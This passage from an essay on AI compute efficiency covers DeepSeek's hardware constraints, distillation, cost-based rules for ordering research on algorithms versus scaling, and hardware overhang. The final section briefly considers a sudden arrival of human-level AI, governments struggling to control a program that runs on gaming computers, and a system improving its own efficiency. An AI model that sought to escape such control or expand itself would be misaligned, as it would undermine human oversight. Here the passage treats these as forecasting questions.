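| 10¹⁵ | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.4 times as much |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 1.00 | the same |
| 2×10¹⁶ | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.3 times as much |
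| 10¹⁹ | 0.63 | 0.53 | 15 times as much |
| 10²² | 0.40 | 0.28 | 210 times as much |
| 10²⁵ | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3,100 times as much |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the new method does worse than the old one, and a researcher with that budget would reasonably reject it. At 2×10¹⁶, its error is less than 2 per cent lower, a gap that a luckier choice of settings could hide. At 10²⁵, about half the computation used to train GPT-4, the old method would need about 60 times the computation of Grok 4's training run to match it.

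Some efficient methods may be hard to recognise without a large computer. The transformer was easier to spot because it was already ahead in the smallest experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that large computing budgets make good ideas more obvious. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Forethought also notes that some improvements work better at small scale, and cites a study in which filtering the training text helped on small budgets but hurt on large ones.

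Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing slopes. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia chips of a model introduced in 2017, and found a clear difference between the two designs. But they knew which designs to compare, and small experiments can give the wrong slope. Kaplan's team underestimated how much text large models need partly because its own models were small.

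The example also provides little evidence about the kind of algorithm an efficiency-first researcher wants, because a method that saves computation only at 10²⁵ FLOP isn't one that reasons well on modest hardware. The compact program that Byrnes imagines would show its advantage on a gaming card, although an unfinished version might not.

### Did a shortage of chips make DeepSeek efficient?

If large budgets help researchers find good methods, a shortage of chips should slow them down. Yet many people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, until new rules stopped those sales a year later.

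DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report describes how the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 1/88 of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The main techniques were:

- **Mixture of experts.** The network has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, choosing which parts to run as it goes.
- **Compressed memory.** The model stores a shortened record of the text it has already read.
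- **Less precise arithmetic.** Much of the calculation uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.
- **Managing the slow links.** The engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication.

The last technique is the best evidence that the shortage changed the software, because a team with faster links would have had less reason to develop it. It is also the least likely to matter on other machines. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that shortages push people into hand-made tweaks like this, which have no lasting value. That seems too harsh for the rest of the list. Forethought cites two studies suggesting that mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed by a factor that grows with total compute, reaching about 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. But Google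 researchers had already trained large mixture-of-experts networks by 2017, and they weren't short of chips.

The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final training run assumes chips rent for $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure, which also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If the final run accounted for under a quarter of the total computing cost, as Ostrovsky estimates for other developers, DeepSeek's computing alone would have cost over $22 million at the same rate.

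DeepSeek also had far more hardware than V3's final run used. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips before the restrictions. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The company had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, but many more than a university would have.

V3's efficiency was also less unusual than it first appeared. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. At Ho's estimated rate of threefold a year, the computation needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen nearly sevenfold in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei made a similar argument in January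 2025, calling V3 an expected point on a falling cost curve. He runs a competitor and supports the export controls, but the calculation here doesn't rely on his claim.

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek learned from American models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of this. DeepSeek later said it hadn't deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this helped.

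Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Many laboratories have had fewer chips than DeepSeek and produced nothing comparable, so a shortage of chips isn't enough to produce efficient models. The shortage probably influenced which ways of saving computation DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but they also had money, skilled colleagues and a large cluster for experiments. Later Chinese models don't show whether the shortage led to more efficient software, because their developers can also learn from earlier models and from each other. A proper test would compare similar teams that differ only in how many chips they have.

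### Small models with large teachers

Distillation, which may explain part of DeepSeek's progress, complicates any count of how much computation a small model needs. The small model, called the student, usually learns from answers written by a large one, the teacher. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn to copy its probabilities. For a missing word, the teacher might give "sofa" 50 per cent, "chair" 30 per cent and "moon" almost nothing. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the single word in the original text.

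DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 per cent of the computation used for BERT, but training both DistilBERT and its teacher, BERT, took 103 per cent. The method saves computation only when a teacher has many students. With 100 students, the computation per student, including an equal share of the teacher's, would be 4 per cent of that used for BERT.

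Small models can now match much larger ones released shortly before them, at least on tests. In the MIRI researcher's data, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was the first model to reach a particular level of capability, in July 2024. Less than a year later, EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, reached the same level with 1.2 billion parameters, about 1/340 as many. One critic of the analysis said he had no idea how to explain that model's result. Special preparation for the tests could explain some of its score. A model that size also can't store nearly as many facts as Llama 3.1.

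In its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well by practising alone as by learning from a larger model. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter network in both ways. When the network practised on problems by itself and got rewards for correct answers, it solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest. When it learned from R1's written solutions instead, it solved 72.6 per cent.

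So for that network and that amount of practice, the large model was a great help. With more practice or a better learning method, the small network might have done as well alone, but nobody knows how much more computation that would take. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows why a small model's history matters. Epoch AI reports that it does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, despite using the same amount of training computation. A commenter on the MIRI post suspects that gpt-oss-20b may have had a larger teacher. If it did, the comparison leaves out the computation used to train and run that teacher.

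### Where the savings go

When software becomes more efficient, developers rarely use less computation overall. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed something similar in 1865. More efficient steam engines had made coal worth using for more purposes, so Britain burned more of it. Economists call this a rebound, and it happens only if demand rises a lot when the price falls.

In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models meet this condition unusually well. People can watch only so many films, which limits how much computation a streaming service needs. But a model can often give a better answer by reasoning for longer, so there is always a use for more computation. Developers now sell effort settings that let a model reason for longer.

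Greater efficiency hasn't always led to higher energy use. Wiesner and colleagues report that the computation done in data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent. The energy used per unit of computation must have fallen about sixfold. They expect efficiency gains to stop offsetting the growth in computation because cooling and power supply are already near their limits, and because developers would probably use even a thousandfold saving in software for deeper reasoning and more users.

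That is a forecast, and their paper doesn't measure how much of any particular saving developers reused. But it fits the recent record, in which developers have kept increasing the computation they use for training even though, by most estimates, the amount needed for a given capability was falling quickly. Investors might have paid for much of that growth anyway, so the two trends don't prove that efficiency caused it.

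## Should the efficient algorithm come first or later?

Suppose human-level reasoning needs both an efficient algorithm and a lot of hardware. The dispute is then about which to pursue first. Developers who buy the hardware first will have wasted their money if nobody ever finds the algorithm, but if they start with the algorithm, they may spend years looking for something that a larger computer would have made easy to find. Under simple assumptions, the best order can be calculated.

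### Starting with the part most likely to fail

Engineers have a well-known argument for doing the hardest part first. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Astro Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Some people would build the pedestal first so that they have something to show when the boss asks for a progress report. But if nobody can train the monkey, the pedestal is useless.

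Teller runs X, the laboratory for risky inventions at Google's parent company, Alphabet. One of its teams, Foghorn, found a way to turn seawater into fuel. Building the core technology was fairly straightforward, so the team concentrated on whether the fuel could compete on cost within five years, and eventually ended the project. X's *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* describes a routine check of this kind, in which investigators get a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to study an idea's biggest risks. Most ideas go no further.

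An efficiency-first researcher might regard the algorithm as the hard part of the problem and rising test scores as progress on the easy part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar complaint about AI in general. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first step fallacy" in the 1960s. The fallacy is to treat an early success as evidence that the last step will succeed too. Dreyfus writes that someone who climbs a hill has gained height but has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

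In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, so early chess programs were a poor guide to the date. But their basic method was right, since Deep Blue won with the same basic kind of search.

Dreyfus goes further and denies that there is any reason to think AI is possible. That doesn't follow, because a bad argument that AI will succeed isn't evidence that it will fail. A reviewer of one of his earlier books made much the same point in The New York Review of Books, concluding that his arguments left the question open. The reviewer also identified the assumption Dreyfus most wanted to reject, that solving complex problems takes only more of what solves simple ones. Scale-first developers rely on something close to this assumption today, as does anyone who expects small puzzle solvers such as HRM to grow into general reasoners.

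### A rule for ordering the parts

Suppose every part of a project must succeed, and the team stops as soon as one fails. To minimize the average cost, the team should divide each part's cost by its chance of failure and work from the lowest result to the highest. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021) report in *Time-critical testing and search problems* that three researchers discovered this rule independently between 1960 and 1969. Parts that will probably fail should come early because a failure saves the cost of everything after it, as should cheap parts, because the team loses little by trying them.

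Suppose that looking for the algorithm costs 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, while scaling costs 100 and has a 90 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else. The ratio is 10/0.8, or 12.5, for the algorithm and 100/0.1, or 1,000, for scaling. The average costs are

algorithm first: 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30

scaling first: 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109

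Starting with the algorithm saves 79 on average, and the chance that both parts succeed is 18 per cent in either order.

The team should still search for the algorithm first if the search costs anything up to 800, eight times as much as scaling. This is mainly because scaling rarely fails in this example, and a team learns little from a step that was almost certain to work.

According to *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (2008), researchers who study project planning have typically ignored the risk of failure. In a plan that ignores this risk, the two parts cost 110 in either order, so the team has no reason to begin with the algorithm.

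A scale-first developer could object that the project doesn't need both parts, because enough hardware would succeed by itself. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives a rule for projects in which any one part is enough, which is to divide each part's cost by its chance of success instead and start with the lowest ratio. The ratios are 50 for the algorithm and about 111 for scaling, so the algorithm still comes first. The advantage is small, because starting with the algorithm costs 90 on average, compared with 101 for starting with scaling. If the search for the algorithm cost more than about 22, the team should scale first. The case for starting with the algorithm is therefore much weaker for people who believe that scaling alone could succeed.

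In practice, laboratories work on both at once. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, in their model, the only good reason to do so is a deadline. Attempting both parts together costs 110, which is 80 more than starting with the algorithm. A company that fears a rival will reach human-level reasoning first might consider the extra cost worth the time saved.

### If scaling makes the algorithm easier to find

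The rule assumes that success in one part doesn't change the chances of the other. Suppose instead that a scaled-up system raises the chance of finding the algorithm from 20 to 60 per cent, perhaps because it helps with the research. Scaling first still costs 109 on average, but the chance that both parts succeed rises from 18 to 54 per cent. The better order now depends on how much success is worth:

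| Value of success | Average gain, algorithm first | Average gain, scaling first |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −3 | −28 |
| 200 | 6 | −1 |
| 300 | 24 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 431 |

Scaling first is the better choice if success is worth more than about 219, because it costs 79 more and adds 36 percentage points to the chance of success. If success is worth 1,000, scaling first is justified as long as it raises the chance of finding the algorithm from 20 to at least 29 per cent. People who expect human-level reasoning to be very valuable can therefore favour scaling first even if they think it helps the search only slightly.

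A team could also search for the algorithm first, scale up whatever the result, and search again if the first search failed. With these figures, that costs 117 on average and gives the same 54 per cent chance, if the second search would have found anything the first one did. The early search is cheap, but it adds to the total cost because the team buys the hardware either way. An early failure saves money only if it would make the team stop, and a company that can sell its scaled-up systems in the meantime probably wouldn't stop.

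The algorithm could also help with scaling. If finding it first cut the cost of scaling from 100 to 20, starting with the algorithm would cost only 14 on average. But scaling first would still be the better choice if success were worth more than about 264, because its much higher chance of success would then outweigh its extra cost.

With only two parts, anyone can compare the two orders directly. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete when there are many parts that affect each other, so no known method always finds the best order quickly. A more serious difficulty for AI research is that nobody knows the probabilities. Agnetis and colleagues suggest estimating them from past data, but no past project has reached human-level reasoning.

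Their model also assumes that every test gives the right answer. In practice, a team can spend its budget and miss an algorithm that exists, or succeed and be wrong about the reason, as the ablations of HRM showed. Cheap early tests are worth less when their results are unreliable.

### Karpathy's staircase

The idea that efficiency should come later goes back at least to Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders. The New York Review of Books quotes him as suggesting that researchers might need experience with working intelligent systems, however makeshift, before they could design "more economical schemes". Minsky was describing what engineers might learn from such systems, whereas in Karpathy's 2024 argument the large system itself helps to make its smaller successor.

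Karpathy compares training a language model to a closed-book exam in which the model must recite any passage on the internet from its first few words. This rewards memorisation, which he thinks models do much better than people. In the post that Willison reproduces, Karpathy describes a staircase of improvement in which each model rewrites the training text for the next.

The staircase ends at a "perfect training set". Karpathy expects that even GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, would be a strong model by 2024 standards if trained on it, although it might forget some of its chemistry. New Savanna (2024), a blog, quotes him as also saying that most people would probably consider GPT-2 smart with some setting of its parameters. Such a setting could exist without anyone having a practical way to find it, and Karpathy proposes the staircase as a way to do so.

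Developers have since produced some evidence for his view. EXAONE 4.0 is smaller than the largest GPT-2 but matched the test results of a far larger model, though special preparation may have helped it. DeepSeek's R1 experiment is better evidence, because the same network did far better when it learned from a large model than when it practised alone. Cowley's team also needed a large model of the visual cortex before it could make a small one.

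The commercial history also fits, since developers turned to smaller models once enough people were using the large ones. Epoch AI reports that developers began to train smaller models for longer after March 2023, as running models became a larger share of their costs. For example, the largest versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 at first release both had 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3 took more computation to train.

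However, all this evidence concerns small models trained with help from large models or on vast amounts of text. None of it shows that scale helps people discover a new way of learning. The closest evidence is that some improvements save more computation as computing budgets grow, which makes them easier to notice on a large computer. But TRM's designer improved on HRM with only a few chips and a few days of training. A large computer may therefore help a lot in finding a compact reasoner by Karpathy's route, but much less in finding one that learns from as little data as a child does.

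### Who is betting on what

Some researchers have left large laboratories, or avoided them, to look for new methods. The most prominent, Sutskever, said in his November 2025 interview with Patel that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion. He argued that the money went further than it seemed because larger rivals use much of their computing power to run products. Yann LeCun, whose team trained the digit-reading network of 1989, announced the same month that he was leaving Meta to start a company and build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Chollet and Knoop founded the laboratory Ndea in January 2025 to combine neural networks with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit a set of examples.

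Of these, only Ndea's approach centres on efficient learning in the way Chollet's definition of intelligence would suggest. Sutskever and LeCun want a new method, but not necessarily one that runs on a small computer.

Flapping Airplanes has attracted money unusually fast. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) describes a two-month-old laboratory of 11 people that was putting off customers and revenue to focus on research. It raised a further $1 billion on 21 October 2026, according to Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026), at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation of $1.5 billion.

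The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The low end is reasonable if one counts only words. A person who hears 146 million words by age 20 has heard about a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. The high end would require a model trained on nearly 150 trillion words. Asher Spector told TechCrunch that a model a million times more data-efficient would probably be a million times easier to put into the economy. He was overselling, since a shortage of data is only one of the things that stop businesses from using AI.

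TBPN Digest reports that Aidan Smith suspects data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run, and might even be larger than today's models, as the brain is. However, UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* reports that the company aims to build models that are cheaper to train and use.

The technical work UA.News describes is a "megakernel", a single program that can train a model, run it and play a video game on the same graphics chip. The founders say it leaves the chip idle less often. This could make their experiments cheaper, but any laboratory that scales up could use the hardware more fully in a similar way. It doesn't show that they have found a learner that needs less data, so in Teller's terms it is a good pedestal, meaning useful work on the easier part of the problem.

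Other groups are also looking for more efficient algorithms. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, has started Core Automation to look for designs that need far less training data, and that the company was seeking up to $1 billion. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge of the brain could make AI algorithms much more efficient. They note that a language model stops learning after one long period of training, whereas animals keep learning over periods from seconds to years. They also say that much of the research they want is beyond any single laboratory, and suggest particle physics and the Webb space telescope as models for organising it.

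So the search for new methods is expensive. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion in total, enough for several training runs at the cost Bengio and colleagues report, hundreds of millions of dollars each. Under the ordering rule, that expense alone is no reason to postpone the search. But it makes the search hard to describe as a small, cheap test that a team can run before committing serious money.

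The large laboratories are betting that scale will help them find the missing methods, which is the purpose of the plan Patel describes, to automate AI research first. Their bet matches the example in which scaling raises the algorithm's chance of success. If the plan works, starting with scale will have been the right order even if human-level reasoning needs a very different algorithm. If automated researchers can only refine known methods, that chance stays near 20 per cent and the laboratories will already have paid for the hardware.

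Investments are weak evidence of whether investors think the efficient algorithm should come first, because they can fund both approaches. GV's *Better Wings* explains the firm's investment in Flapping Airplanes by predicting that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". But GV invests Alphabet's money, and Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, which trains some of the largest models. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone who scales up, is reportedly an investor in Flapping Airplanes too.

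### If the algorithm arrives after the hardware

The order also affects how suddenly human-level AI would arrive. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that far exceeds what a new program needs. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the argument that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why the answer matters.

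If hardware limits AI, somebody will build the first human-level system as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, so the system's influence can grow only as fast as people build more hardware. If software limits AI, computers will keep improving while researchers search for the algorithm. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg concludes that human-level AI is likely to arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late.

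DeepSeek has an estimated 50,000 chips. It could run only one human-level reasoner if the program needed all of them, but 50,000 copies on the day it got the program if each copy needed a single chip.

Sandberg thought software was more likely than hardware to be the obstacle. He noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Insights depend on earlier insights and experiments take time, so he doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Hardware has contributed more to progress since then than his argument suggests, but some experiments still have to wait for earlier results.

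He worried about a late, sudden arrival because societies would have little time to prepare and the first developers would have strong reasons to neglect safety. One remedy he considered was to remove the software obstacle early, while hardware was still scarce. This is a separate argument for efficiency first, based on safety instead of cost. He thought removing the obstacle would be very hard, since anyone who could easily have done it probably would have.

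It may also be too late to avoid an overhang by finding the algorithm early. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75 per cent chance that a human-level system, after developers have spent a few years improving it, could run at human speed on one high-end gaming computer from January 2023. He cites a figure of 130,000 sales for the graphics card he has in mind, mostly to individuals. If he is right, the overhang already exists, and finding the algorithm a few years sooner would do little to reduce it. Governments would also struggle to control such a program by watching large data centres, because so many people would own a machine that could run it.

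Byrnes considers the objection that early versions of the new algorithm would be so inefficient that they could barely run on the largest clusters. The first human-level system would then use up the spare hardware, and the change would be less sudden. He replies that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A startup or university group might therefore find the algorithm, and might develop it on its existing chips before anyone built a giant version.

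That is a plausible account of who makes the discovery, but a less convincing one of who first reaches human-level reasoning. A group with a promising but inefficient prototype would have good reason to rent more chips or find a richer partner, as Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes's later essay implies.

An inefficient first version would delay the overhang without removing it. Suppose the first system needs 50,000 chips, and better software then cuts the computation it needs threefold a year, which is Ho's estimate for training language models. The system would fit on one chip after about ten years, or after six at the sixfold rate in Epoch's later estimate. Both rates are for training, and the computation needed to run a model may fall at a different rate. The system might also shorten this time by improving its own efficiency. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a forum post, claims that the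 brain's learning algorithm would fit in a handful of papers. It allows up to ten years after publication to get the algorithm running at scale, and up to ten more before a startup could afford to surpass the smartest person.

Sandberg's gradual case also has a weakness, because he assumed that the first human-level system would need nearly all of its owner's hardware to run. Today's models need far more computation to train than to use. Epoch and Ostrovsky estimate that training Grok 4 took as much computation as writing about 5 trillion short chatbot replies. A laboratory that reached human-level reasoning by scaling up would therefore own enough chips to run many copies as soon as training ended. Even so, fewer groups could do this by scaling up than with a program that runs on a gaming computer, because few can afford the training.
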